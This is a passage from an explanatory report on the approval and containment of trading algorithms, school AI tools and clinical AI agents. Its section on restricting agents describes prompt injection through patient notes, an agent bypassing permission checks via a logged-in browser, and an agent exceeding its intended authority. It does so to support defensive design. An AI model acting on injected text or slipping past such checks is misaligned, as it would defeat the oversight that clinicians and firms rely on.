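Conformance testing checks only whether the share-selling agent's orders reach the exchange in the right form and whether the agent reads the exchange's data properly. An agent could pass and still sell at a bad time, so the firm has to look for poor trading decisions in its other tests.

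Article 5 does not specify the rank of the person who authorises deployment, require that person to be independent of the developers, or set out what evidence they must see. Other articles partly compensate by requiring firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, and to give risk control and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms. But a firm could still satisfy the authorisation requirement with a signature from someone who understands the algorithm poorly.

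The requirement also applies only to algorithms that lead to order execution. If software picks shares to buy and a person then places the orders by hand, RTS 6 does not require this authorisation. Human involvement therefore matters more here than in ESMA's reading of the definition, but only if the person places the orders rather than just approving them.

For the share-selling agent, the preset limits would cover much of its existing task scope and add a cap on the number of exchanges. According to a recital, part of the regulation's introductory explanation, a firm introducing an algorithm should set cautious limits and monitor it more closely, even if the algorithm has already run successfully on another venue. Controlled deployment should ensure that the algorithm performs as expected in the live environment, according to the same recital. This requirement is more relevant to Knight's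 problem than the tests are, because a test environment would not have contained the missed server.

Each year the firm's risk managers write a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, examine the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. The stress tests use twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. ESMA wants the self-assessment to state whether the firm complies with each article of the regulation. That would make omissions easier to spot, though Knight's experience suggests that a firm can have a complete list of controls and still have a bad gap in them.

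### Registering the people who design algorithms

US rules put more weight on who builds the algorithm. Since January 30, 2017, FINRA, which oversees brokerages, has required anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy to pass the Series 57 exam and register as a securities trader (*SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*, 2016). The same requirement applies to those who supervise this work day to day. The rule covers strategies for shares and for preferred or convertible debt securities, and FINRA's examples include programs that divide a large order into smaller ones.

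FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one registered person who knows both the trading strategy and its code well enough to judge whether the resulting algorithm complies with the rules. Junior developers and staff who only integrate an algorithm into the firm's systems generally don't have to register, so the technician who missed Knight's eighth server would probably have been exempt.

The rule is also easier to apply to software that a firm writes itself. If a trading firm buys a ready-made algorithm from an outside company, the algorithm's designers do not have to register, but the employee who monitors it at the trading firm does. If the firm commissions a custom algorithm, the employee who directs the work must register. If an agent is built on a general-purpose language model, the people who trained the model would normally fall outside the rule, even though they may have influenced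 the agent's decisions most.

FINRA's *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015) states that firms must have appropriate policies for reviewing and testing their algorithms. The details are suggested practices, including approval protocols suited to the size of a code change, testing by people independent of the developers, and a limited pilot that expands only as results come in. An American firm therefore has more freedom than a European one in choosing who authorises an algorithm, but it must still follow the market access rule and FINRA's general rules on supervision.

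### When a changed model needs new approval

RTS 6 requires fresh authorisation for a "substantial update" but doesn't define the term. In its briefing, ESMA equates it with a material change, meaning any modification that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. The law firm Macfarlanes describes this definition as broad in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

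FINRA defines a "significant modification" more narrowly, generally as a change to the algorithm's code that affects the logic and functioning of the strategy. ESMA's definition determines when a firm should test again, while FINRA's determines which changes a registered trader must be responsible for. The table applies both definitions to the share-selling agent to show how much depends on their wording. Some of the answers are inferences.

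| Change to the agent | ESMA's briefing | FINRA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| New method of dividing the block into small orders | Reason to retest | Significant |
| Different supplier of price data | Reason to retest | Generally not significant |
| Use on a second exchange | Reason to retest | Probably not significant if the code stays the same |
| Monthly retraining on recent trades | Reason to retest | Unclear, because the definition refers to code |
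| New version of the vendor's language model | Reason to retest, as a modified machine-learning component | Unclear, for the same reason |

Retraining can change a model's decisions without any change to its code. A firm that read FINRA's 2016 definition of a modification literally could therefore treat a retrained model as unmodified. That would be a poor reading, because FINRA was concerned with the logic of the strategy, but the text does not rule it out.

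ESMA names retraining explicitly, but its briefing is also not entirely clear about when retraining requires new tests. It requires testing after every material change, but lists retraining among the cases where it would be "good practice" to consider retesting. A firm that retrains its model every week could argue that most rounds change too little to matter. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, but it does not say how to measure the accumulated change. One sensible method would be to run each new version and the last approved version on the same past market days, and to require new authorisation once their orders differ by more than a set amount.

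A firm may not know when a vendor changes an algorithm, but ESMA holds the firm "fully and solely responsible" for third-party algorithms. ESMA wants contracts that give the firm access to test documents and let it suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent. For a language model that runs on the vendor's servers, the firm would also need advance notice of new versions, and preferably the right to stay on the old one until it has tested the replacement. Otherwise the firm may be using a version that the designated person has not authorised.

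A trading model can start behaving differently even if nobody has updated it. If it reads the news, for example, an unfamiliar kind of story may lead it to make decisions that never came up in testing. Re-approval rules do not cover this case, which is one reason for preset limits and monitoring.

### What ESMA expects of firms that use AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA applies the existing duties to AI by asking national regulators to check how firms consider it in their annual self-assessments. ESMA also cites Article 2 of RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

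CMS observes that many AI tools may not be explainable. How serious this is depends on what kind of explanation ESMA means. Compliance staff can have a general understanding of a neural network's purpose, training data, test results and limits without being able to say why it made a particular trade. Article 2 seems to ask only for the general understanding. If national regulators demand reasons for individual trades, firms using large models often won't be able to supply them, and the regulation does not clearly require them to.

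The EU's AI Act currently adds little to the approval requirements for trading algorithms because it does not class trading as a high-risk use. ESMA notes, however, that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for compliance. The law firm CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice. The executing firm may never have seen or tested the other firm's algorithm.

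### How British firms carry out the approvals

The United Kingdom still applies its own version of RTS 6, and its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has checked how firms follow it. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined the self-assessments and supporting documents of ten principal trading firms and met with them.

Most of the firms had documented procedures for deploying algorithms and a clear definition of a material change. Many required approval from several parts of the business. Firms released algorithms gradually, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Some firms had a senior manager approve every change, regardless of its size. This avoids having to define a substantial update, but approval could become a formality if there are many changes. Other firms looked for changes that staff had wrongly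 classed as minor.

The weaknesses were mostly in the parts of the process that an AI agent would strain most. Some firms that used third-party algorithms did not understand well how the vendor had developed them and relied on the vendor's own simulation tests. Some firms had out-of-date policies or had never written down what counted as a material change. The FCA obtained attestations, or formal assurances about improvements, from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

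These findings are good evidence that firms actually carry out internal approval, at least among specialised trading firms. They are much weaker evidence that approval works, because the FCA did not report how many faulty algorithms the approvals had stopped or let through.

### Approval by the exchange in India

In India, a broker needs the stock exchange's permission for the algorithms it offers retail investors, under *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), issued by the securities regulator, SEBI. The exchange also decides which outside providers may take part. The rules distinguish "white box" algorithms, whose logic is disclosed, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is not, and providers of black box algorithms must register as research analysts. An agent based on a language model would presumably be a black box. After several delays, the full framework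 was due to apply from April 1, 2026 (SEBI, 2025).

It makes sense to treat retail investors differently because they lack the risk managers and compliance staff who can examine an algorithm at a trading firm. The exchange provides some of that scrutiny. Exchange review would help less against a failure like Knight's, which arose on the firm's own servers after the code was finished.

The exchanges also have to distinguish people who write algorithms from people who buy them. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the National Stock Exchange had tightened access through static IP addresses, fixed internet addresses from which a customer's own program can send orders. Akila News (2026) reported that the exchange now restricts this access to investors who program their own algorithms, which excludes customers who use a vendor's ready-made one.

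According to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026), SEBI's chairman announced in October that the regulator is also preparing AI guidelines that would include human oversight, accountability standards and kill switches. SEBI is considering a sandbox where firms could test new AI tools under controlled conditions while the regulator works out what safeguards they need.

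## Who approves AI tools and textbooks before pupils use them

A company can sell an AI tutor to a school in England or the United States without a regulator examining it first. Neither country has a general approval requirement like the FDA's clearance of medical devices. The European Union's AI Act covers some educational software, but suppliers assess their own compliance. Most of the scrutiny therefore falls to the buyer. In England that is usually a school or group of schools, and in the United States it is often a district, the local body that runs an area's public schools. Governments publish expectations for suppliers, and parents must agree to some uses of their children's data. South Korea came closest to a clearance system in 2024, when its education ministry reviewed AI textbooks one by one before schools could choose them.

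### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out the standards an AI product should meet for schools and colleges in England to consider it safe. The department first published this guidance in January 2025 and added four areas on January 19, 2026. It is mainly for suppliers, who are also responsible for the technology they build on. If a small company's AI tutor runs on another firm's language model, the small company has to make sure that the model meets the standards too.

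The supplier should state what the product is for, including the age of the pupils and any special educational needs, and choose one or more of eight use cases:

1. creating lesson plans and other teaching materials;
2. personalised learning and accessibility;
3. marking and analysis of pupils' performance;
4. tutors and other chatbots;
5. research and writing aids;
6. tools for active and collaborative learning;
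7. school administration;
8. anything else, with an explanation.

The list does not rule out any use because of its last category, whereas a medical device is cleared only for specific uses. The supplier's choice still matters because several standards mainly concern particular use cases.

For products that pupils use themselves, filters should block harmful material throughout a conversation. They should cover images and several languages, and should also work on a pupil's own phone if the pupil has logged in with a school account. The product should record prompts and responses, and alert staff when a pupil looks for prohibited material or discloses something that suggests they are at risk. Before activation, the supplier should confirm how to reach the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting children from harm.

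Other standards also apply to products for teachers. Suppliers should test their products with a realistic range of users, retest new versions before release, assess the risks of every product and run a formal complaints procedure. The retesting resembles what ESMA expects for trading algorithms, but the department does not specify which tests to run or what counts as passing.

The four new areas are cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks reported in Schools Week that Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, justified the update partly by citing high-profile cases that suggested a link between chatbots and self-harm.

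The cognitive standards are meant to stop software from doing pupils' thinking for them. Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor for 3/4 + 1/8. By default, the tutor should ask for a first step or offer a hint, such as looking for a common denominator, and give the answer or a complete worked example only after "a genuine learner attempt". If the pupil clicks a button to reveal the solution, the tutor should record this and report it to the teacher. Switching to a mode that gives full solutions more readily should take extra effort or require the teacher's approval.

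To discourage emotional dependence, products should avoid human names and phrases such as "I think", except in short role plays such as language practice. They should also enforce a session time limit that pupils cannot bypass. Teachers can override it but should record a reason. Under the mental health standards, products should monitor for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm or a sudden increase in night-time use, direct the pupil to people who can help, and notify the safeguarding lead where appropriate. The manipulation standards also cover teachers' products and rule out flattery, unjustified confidence and steering users towards paid options.

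Much of this is hard to verify. The department does not define a genuine attempt, so a pupil might unlock the solution by typing a random number. It also sets no acceptable rate of missed cases or false alarms for detecting distress. A supplier could claim to comply even if its AI tutor sent the safeguarding lead dozens of needless warnings a week or missed most of the pupils in trouble.

### A worksheet generator and a tutor

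The standards treat the agent that prepares a fractions worksheet for a teacher very differently from a tutor that discusses fractions with pupils.

| Standard | Worksheet generator used by a teacher | Tutor that talks to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Supplier names the subject and age group | The same |
| Filtering and monitoring | Not aimed at this product | Blocks harmful material, keeps logs and alerts staff |
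| Security and privacy | Supplier protects the pupils' results and explains where it processes them | The same, for everything pupils type |
| Testing and governance | Supplier tests new versions and handles complaints | The same, with children among the testers |
| Cognitive development | Not aimed at this product | Gives hints before solutions |
| Emotional development and mental health | Not aimed at these products | Limits sessions and responds to distress |
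| Manipulation | No flattery or pressure on the teacher | No flattery or pressure on the pupil |

This division makes sense if the teacher reads the worksheet before handing it out. The teacher has to catch any wrong method in the answer key, because the department sets no minimum accuracy and expects only that a product "consistently perform as intended".

The easier version for four pupils makes the classification less certain, because the department counts adaptive content as personalised learning, one of the uses it lists as requiring filtering and hints for pupils. A generator that only the teacher operates probably still falls outside those standards. If the supplier later lets pupils open their own worksheets and ask for help, it has added a tutor and should revise the stated purpose.

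### Who checks a supplier's claims

The guidance names no body that certifies products and no penalty for failing to meet the standards. Suppliers can declare that they comply. Teachmate (2026), whose platform for teachers has more than 380,000 users by its own count, published a table of how it meets each standard nine days after the update. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had also worked with the department on developing the standards. They probably understand the standards well, but a school that reads the table is still relying on the supplier's own account of its compliance.

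A statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, describes the standards as safeguards that developers "must meet". The guidance mostly uses "should" and "expect", which better reflects its legal force. Suppliers may also need help interpreting the guidance. The department is working with the University of Oxford on practical examples, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*.

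Some of the duties behind the standards are binding. Data protection and equality law apply whether or not a supplier follows the guidance, as does the Online Safety Act for some services. The guidance itself gives schools no way to enforce the standards, but a school can do so by writing them into its contract, preferably with a right to see the supplier's test results.

### Educational uses under the EU's AI Act

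The AI Act classes four uses of AI in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gains admission, or assigning people to schools and courses;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning;
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

Generating a lesson is usually not high-risk because it does not involve a decision about a particular pupil, such as whether to admit them.

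But the second category may cover more than marking. If the teacher names four pupils who need an easier worksheet, the agent only writes it. If the agent picks the pupils itself from the whole class's results, it evaluates learning outcomes in order to steer learning, which is probably a high-risk use. An AI tutor that adjusts its difficulty to each pupil's answers could be high-risk for the same reason. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and sorting pupils by their performance may well count as profiling.

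Even when an educational system is classified as high-risk, its supplier assesses its conformity itself, without anything like FDA clearance or the notified body that examines many medical devices. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A public school must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, and assign competent staff to oversee it. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for educational uses to December 2, 2027.

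Since February 2025, the EU has banned schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor that looks for distress in what a pupil types, as it should under England's standards, would probably fall outside the ban.

### When parents or schools must consent

US federal law does not require anyone to approve an educational AI tool as such, but it sometimes requires consent to the use of pupils' data. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a school generally needs a parent's written consent before it discloses identifiable information from a pupil's records. An exception covers companies that do work the school would otherwise give its own staff, as long as the school directly controls how they use the records. If the school has this arrangement with the maker of the worksheet agent, the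 agent can probably send the four pupils' names and scores to the company's server without parental consent. A teacher who pasted the same information into a personal chatbot account would probably need the parents' consent.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires many online services to obtain a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long allowed a school to consent on the parent's behalf if the service uses the information only for education. Parents can therefore have less say over an AI tutor used at school than over the same tutor used at home.

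New York State also requires each vendor to sign an agreement about how it will handle pupils' information. The city's school system checks this in a review that every tool must pass before pupils use it, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. That review currently covers only privacy and security, so an AI tutor that stores data safely could pass even if it teaches fractions badly. The school system plans to add checks for bias and for whether tools help pupils learn.

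In England, pupils own the copyright in their original stories and drawings. Under the product safety standards, a supplier needs permission from a parent or guardian before using the work of a pupil under 18 to train a model or for other commercial purposes.

### New York City and Los Angeles bar student use

On September 2, 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) describes New York's restrictions as the broadest in the country, but Los Angeles included high schools in its restrictions.

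| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to 8th grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What the district bars | Software with generative AI that pupils use, plus companion chatbots in every grade | Generative AI on district devices and accounts |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Exceptions | Assistive technology, needed tools for English learners, career courses and five high school pilots | None in the initial local report |
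| Next step | Advisory report in April 2027 | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year |

New York's pilots may involve at most 50,000 high school students, about 5% of all pupils. Each school can enter up to five classes, and a trained teacher must supervise all use. One of the five tools, Edia, coaches students through maths problems, only in class and for up to 20 minutes a week. These limits are unusually precise, but New York City Public Schools describes the evaluation plan as "limited". Unless the pilots compare students with similar classmates who don't use the tools, they will provide little evidence of how the tools affect learning.

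Teachers in New York can use approved AI to plan lessons, but not to grade or to make decisions such as placement and promotion. A fifth-grade teacher could ask an approved agent for a fractions worksheet, but the pupils could not use a tutor based on the same model.

The district had planned to leave more decisions to teachers. In March it proposed a traffic-light system that put almost all student use in a yellow category, where individual teachers would decide. It paused the plan after a backlash, and the chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

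Los Angeles school district officials barred pupils from using AI before the elected school board had settled its policy. The board had created a committee in June to recommend rules on AI. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that officials surprised board members by announcing the block at the committee's first meeting. Until then, pupils aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. The committee's chair largely agreed with the restrictions but did not expect them to be permanent.

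Both districts must decide what counts as an AI tool. Los Angeles uses software that blocks websites and apps in an AI category. The software works on a personal device only if the pupil has signed in with a district account, so pupils can still do homework with a chatbot on their phones. In New York, it was unclear days before term which tools the policy covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that such bans are very difficult to carry out because companies are building AI into so many other products.

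A school has much less power over which AI tools its pupils use when a supplier bundles them with something the school already depends on, as Google does with its search engine. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* reports that the AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments in its tests, and that no administrator could turn off the AI in Search. According to Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*, Google announced in November that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement. If Google keeps to this, a district with a moratorium may have to choose between that policy and a search engine its pupils use every day.

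### South Korea's approved AI textbooks

South Korea's education ministry announced its AI digital textbooks in June 2023. The software would analyse each pupil's level and pace, adapt the lessons and give teachers the resulting data. The ministry's certification examined what the products taught, unlike New York's privacy review.

The review began in September 2024. A committee of experts and serving teachers checked the textbooks' content and technical quality, according to The Asia Business Daily, and the process included an appeal stage. On November 29 the ministry published a list of the 76 textbooks that had passed, out of 146 submitted, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Schools then chose from the list, and the textbooks entered maths, English and computing classes in selected grades in the term starting in March 2025.

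Almost half of the submissions failed the review, but it still had serious gaps. *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) reports that state auditors later found the ministry had skipped a pilot, had not checked well enough whether the textbooks suited real classrooms, and had issued certification notices before establishing the technical standards. Once lessons began, pupils and teachers complained of factual errors and software glitches, and teachers reported heavier workloads, according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. A committee can read every page of a printed textbook but can only sample what adaptive software might show a pupil, so a pilot would have been the obvious way to find some of the remaining problems.

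The textbooks lost their legal status through a political dispute about the whole programme. The opposition argued that there had been too little public discussion and passed a bill to reclassify them as "educational materials", but the acting president vetoed it. The ministry then made adoption voluntary. On August 4, 2025, under a new government, the National Assembly passed another amendment, limiting textbooks to printed books and e-books. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill* (2025) described the textbooks as effectively abolished after four months, although schools could still choose to use them.

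The minister responsible for the programme, Lee Ju-ho, had warned that the bill would remove control over the textbooks' quality by making them educational materials, which do not go through certification (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Digital Textbooks Exclude Korean and Practical Arts*). This was a reasonable objection to the bill but not to voluntary adoption, since a ministry could review AI textbooks and still let schools decline them. Under South Korea's law, however, ending the textbooks' official status also ended the requirement for outside review.

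Few pupils used the textbooks much. About 30% of schools adopted them. Hong reports that within those schools, an average of only 8.1% of pupils used the platform on ten or more days between March and May 2025, and 60% never logged in. The period was short and the textbooks' future was uncertain, so these figures don't prove that the textbooks taught badly. They do show that ministry approval was not enough to get the software into regular use.

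In November 2025 the publishers filed a constitutional complaint about the reclassification, and on June 23, 2026, more than ten of them sued the ministry for about 200 billion won ($129 million). They argue that they invested because of government policy and lost money when it changed. The industry puts its total investment at 800 billion won, while the state spent 1.41 trillion won on preparations. According to Hong, the main question in the damages suit is how far the courts will recognise the losses of companies that relied on the government.

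South Korea's government still plans to use AI in schools. In August 2026, its education ministry announced plans to connect with the AI teaching platforms of regional education offices and to introduce a system by 2029 that helps teachers assess pupils' work. The ministry's published summary does not include a new certification scheme for AI teaching software.

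## Restricting an agent to its assigned task

A supplier's stated purpose and a hospital committee's approval cannot by themselves stop an agent from acting outside its task. An agent approved to summarise notes can still order a blood test if the record system accepts the order. To confine the agent, the deployer has to set permissions that match the task and have other software check them whenever the agent tries to act.

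### Instructions and permissions

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write an instruction such as "read only this patient's notes and do not order anything" in its prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. The model will often comply, but nothing guarantees it. It may lose track of the instruction during a long task, or treat a sentence in one of the notes as a newer instruction.

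A separate program enforces permissions outside the model. The model can only propose an action, such as opening a particular document, and the program refuses it if the rules don't allow it, even if the model gives good reasons. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, similarly treat mandatory approval and interruption as constraints "that the agent cannot bypass". Instructions remain useful for wishes that are hard to turn into rules, such as "concentrate on the breathlessness".

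*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for explicit action permissions, lists of approved tools, audit logs and predefined escalation points for clinical agents. A deployer could set these up as follows:

1. Give the agent its own identity. If it borrows a physician's login, it inherits all the physician's rights, and the log attributes its actions to the physician.
2. Link each task to the person the agent acts for, so that it cannot open a record that this person may not open.
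3. List the data it may read and the tools it may use. Anything not on the list is off limits.
4. Limit amounts and time, for example to 200 documents and 30 minutes.
5. Check every tool call, meaning every request by the model to use another program, against these rules before carrying it out.
6. Make the permissions expire when the task ends, and let a named person withdraw them sooner.

### A summary for one appointment

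Suppose the agent may read one patient's notes before a 10 o'clock appointment and save a draft summary, but may not sign, order or send anything. Many health apps request access to records through SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health data, and SMART adds a way to authorise apps to access that data. When the physician opens the agent from the patient's record, the hospital's server can issue a token, a temporary pass that lists what the agent may do. The table shows these permissions in simplified form. In SMART's notation, `r` means read, `s` search, `c` create and `u` update.

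| Action | SMART permission | Additional hospital rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read this patient's notes | `patient/DocumentReference.rs` | Ask the physician before opening restricted notes |
| Save a draft | `patient/DocumentReference.c` | Accept only documents marked "preliminary" |
| Sign a document | None, so no `u` | Reject documents marked "final" |
| Order a test or medicine | None for `ServiceRequest` or `MedicationRequest` | Provide no ordering tool |
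| Send a message | None for `Communication` | Provide no e-mail or messaging tool |
| Continue after the appointment | None for `offline_access` | Cancel the token when the appointment ends |

The right-hand column matters because SMART permissions are fairly coarse. Permission to create a document does not by itself distinguish a draft from a signed note. SMART can identify the open appointment to an app without restricting the app to that appointment, so the hospital has to enforce the time limit separately.

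At 9:40 the agent requests a cardiology note from March. The token is valid, the note belongs to the right patient and is not restricted, and the agent is allowed to read notes. The server returns the note and logs the request.

The note mentions that the patient's brother attends the same hospital for an inherited heart condition. The agent requests the brother's notes. The request makes some medical sense, but the token covers only one patient, so the server refuses. The agent can still suggest in the draft that the physician ask about the family history.

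Another note mentions a new medicine from the psychiatric clinic. The hospital restricts that clinic's notes, so when the agent requests the relevant one, the hospital's software holds the request and shows the physician the note's date and title and the agent's reason for the request. The physician approves a single reading of that note, and the agent needs a new approval to read a second psychiatric note. SMART has no built-in way to refer a request to a person, so the hospital or its supplier has to build this step.

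### What the checks can guarantee

*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) proves that a checking program, called a mediation kernel, can keep an agent within its permissions whatever the model outputs. A false or malicious statement in a note might mislead the model, but it cannot add to the agent's permissions. The proof assumes the checks are correct and every action passes through them.

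A hospital may find it hard to make sure that every action passes through the checks. If the agent can also control a web browser in which the physician is logged in to the record system, it could place an order there without making a tool call that the kernel recognises as an order. Removing the agent's access to the browser would be safer than adding another instruction to the prompt.

Lo and colleagues also identify several gaps in their kernel. It does not control what happens inside an approved tool, so a faulty "save draft" tool could publish the draft. It also cannot guarantee that a separate system will apply a permission change made between the check and the action. If the physician withdraws access just after the kernel approves a request to read the note, the record system may still return the note unless it checks again. The same problem can affect tokens, since some servers accept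 a token until it expires without checking whether it has been cancelled, which is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived.

The kernel ties a person's approval to one operation, as with the psychiatric note. In Touba, the agent programming language that Lo and colleagues evaluate, a human checkpoint instead lets the program continue. A supplier could call either one "human approval", so a hospital should ask whether the physician is approving a particular action or whatever the agent does next.

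Lo and colleagues ran seven business tasks with seven models to test whether agents could still finish their work within fixed limits. Using Touba's native interface, six models completed all 35 of their runs and the seventh completed 30. The differences between Touba and other methods were too uncertain to show that one was better. These results suggest that strict permissions need not prevent ordinary work, but they do not measure how much harm the permissions prevent. The researchers tested refusals separately, using scripted cases.

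### Recording which agent had authority

If the draft turns out to contain something from a restricted note, the hospital needs to know how it got there. Lo and colleagues want records to show which agent had authority to act, which tool produced the effect, which resources were available and which human decision was necessary. Their kernel therefore records the checks that justified each step.

A useful log entry for the psychiatric note would record the summarising agent and its version, the physician it acted for, the document, the rule that required approval, and when the physician gave it. An entry that showed only the physician's account opening the document would omit the agent's part in the decision.

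Records become harder to interpret when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the summarising agent asks a translation agent to translate a letter from a foreign hospital. Lo and colleagues propose that the translation agent keep its own permissions and that the record show the chain of requests that led to its action. Their proof covers agents working in sequence, but not several agents acting at once with shared authority. It also assumes a complete log, so a hospital needs other ways to protect its records against crashes and tampering.

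### FINRA's concerns about AI agents

A complete record of this kind would partly address a worry that FINRA raised in 2026. Ruppert warns that complicated multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain. A brokerage may be unable to explain why a model chose an action, but it can record what the agent requested, which rule allowed it and who approved it.

The risks Ruppert lists also include agents that act without human validation and approval, disclose sensitive data, lack expertise in the field, or pursue a badly designed goal that harms investors. Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage, but it can't give the agent expertise or correct its goal.

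FINRA's staff spoke to numerous brokerages and identified six types of agent. The limits in the right-hand column are illustrations, not FINRA's recommendations.

| Type of agent | What it does | A limit the firm could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Handles requests in text or speech, using several systems | Opens only the account of the customer who has logged in |
| Software development | Writes, tests and debugs code, and manages infrastructure | Cannot install code on live servers |
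| Fraud detection and prevention | Analyses data and escalates suspected fraud | Can hold a payment but not close an account |
| Trade and money-laundering surveillance | Monitors alerts and trading for prohibited practices | Cannot dismiss an alert without approval |
| Process automation and optimization | Runs and adapts workflows across several systems | Can change only a set number of records a day |
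| Trade execution | Analyses markets, devises strategies and carries out trades | Trades only assigned stocks, within numerical limits |

Ruppert's warning about agents exceeding a user's "actual or intended" authority covers two problems that need different remedies. If a surveillance agent dismisses an alert despite a rule against it, the firm has failed to enforce the limits of the agent's actual authority. An agent can also exceed its intended authority while staying within its permissions. For example, an employee might ask a fraud agent to investigate one suspicious payment, and the agent might hold every payment to the same recipient, a large electricity company. Each hold is permitted, but the employee never intended hundreds of them. A cap of five holds per investigation would limit the damage, but only if someone anticipated the problem and set the cap beforehand.

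Ruppert's observations don't create new legal requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. Brokerages must still follow securities law, as well as FINRA's rules, which are meant to apply whatever technology a firm uses.

### An automation scope of practice

Someone has to define an agent's scope before anyone can enforce it. Liu and Liu, whose five levels of clinical autonomy range from displaying information to managing care, propose that hospitals write an "automation scope of practice" that records what an AI system may do and under what conditions. The name comes from the rules on which services a nurse, pharmacist or doctor may provide. A separate "autonomy safety case" links the system's authority to evidence from the place where the hospital uses it, and states the remaining risks.

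Pan and colleagues describe four steps for drawing up such a scope. The hospital first divides a workflow into tasks, such as summarising the record or reviewing medicines. It assigns each task to a risk tier, also considering how urgent the task is and how much it depends on a physician's knowledge of the situation. It then looks for reasons to require closer review, such as potentially severe or irreversible harm, conflicting information or a risk of unfair treatment. Finally, it decides who may act on the output, who must supervise or attest to it, and when to involve a second reviewer.

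For the agent preparing the 10 o'clock appointment, the document might allow a draft summary only if the medication list has been updated within the past day. If the connection to the pharmacy fails, the software could withhold the section on medicines and show the physician the reason. Liu and Liu similarly want hospitals to withhold, downgrade or suspend an agent's actions when the conditions supporting them no longer hold. Tying permission to current conditions has an important advantage over an approval that remains valid until somebody remembers to review it.

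The condition about the medication list works well because a computer can check a date. A condition such as "only for stable patients" is harder to apply because someone must define stability and the record must contain current measurements. Writing a detailed scope for every task may also take a lot of staff time. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of the proposal's feasibility, burden and effects on care, and state that their examples do not establish that delegated actions are safe.

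### California's SB 903

California's legislature tried to write this kind of scope into law for psychotherapy. SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 in final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have limited AI mainly to administrative and supplementary support. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve its use to:

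- make therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with patients, unless the FDA had authorised the tool for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law;
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- carry out triage or screening.

The bill made an exception for standardised questionnaires. Without prior approval, AI could have asked the questions, calculated the score by the standard rules and sent the result to a professional. But it could not have used the answers or score to assess the person's condition or decide how urgently they needed care.

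The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions worth up to three points each. An AI tool assigned only to score it could report a total of 14, but could not call this moderate depression, the usual interpretation, or move the person up a waiting list. Software could enforce much of this limit by restricting the tool's output to the nine answers and their total.

The same restriction could cause problems at night. The ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. If someone reported having them nearly every day, the tool could have sent the answers to a professional immediately, but deciding that they were urgent would probably have counted as triage. The bill let AI advise people who expressed serious concerns to talk to a professional about psychotherapy, though it is unclear whether ticking a box would have counted as expressing serious concerns.

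Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, complained before the final amendments that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools. Newsom similarly considered the restrictions too broad, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening determinations, and invited further work on the issue, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

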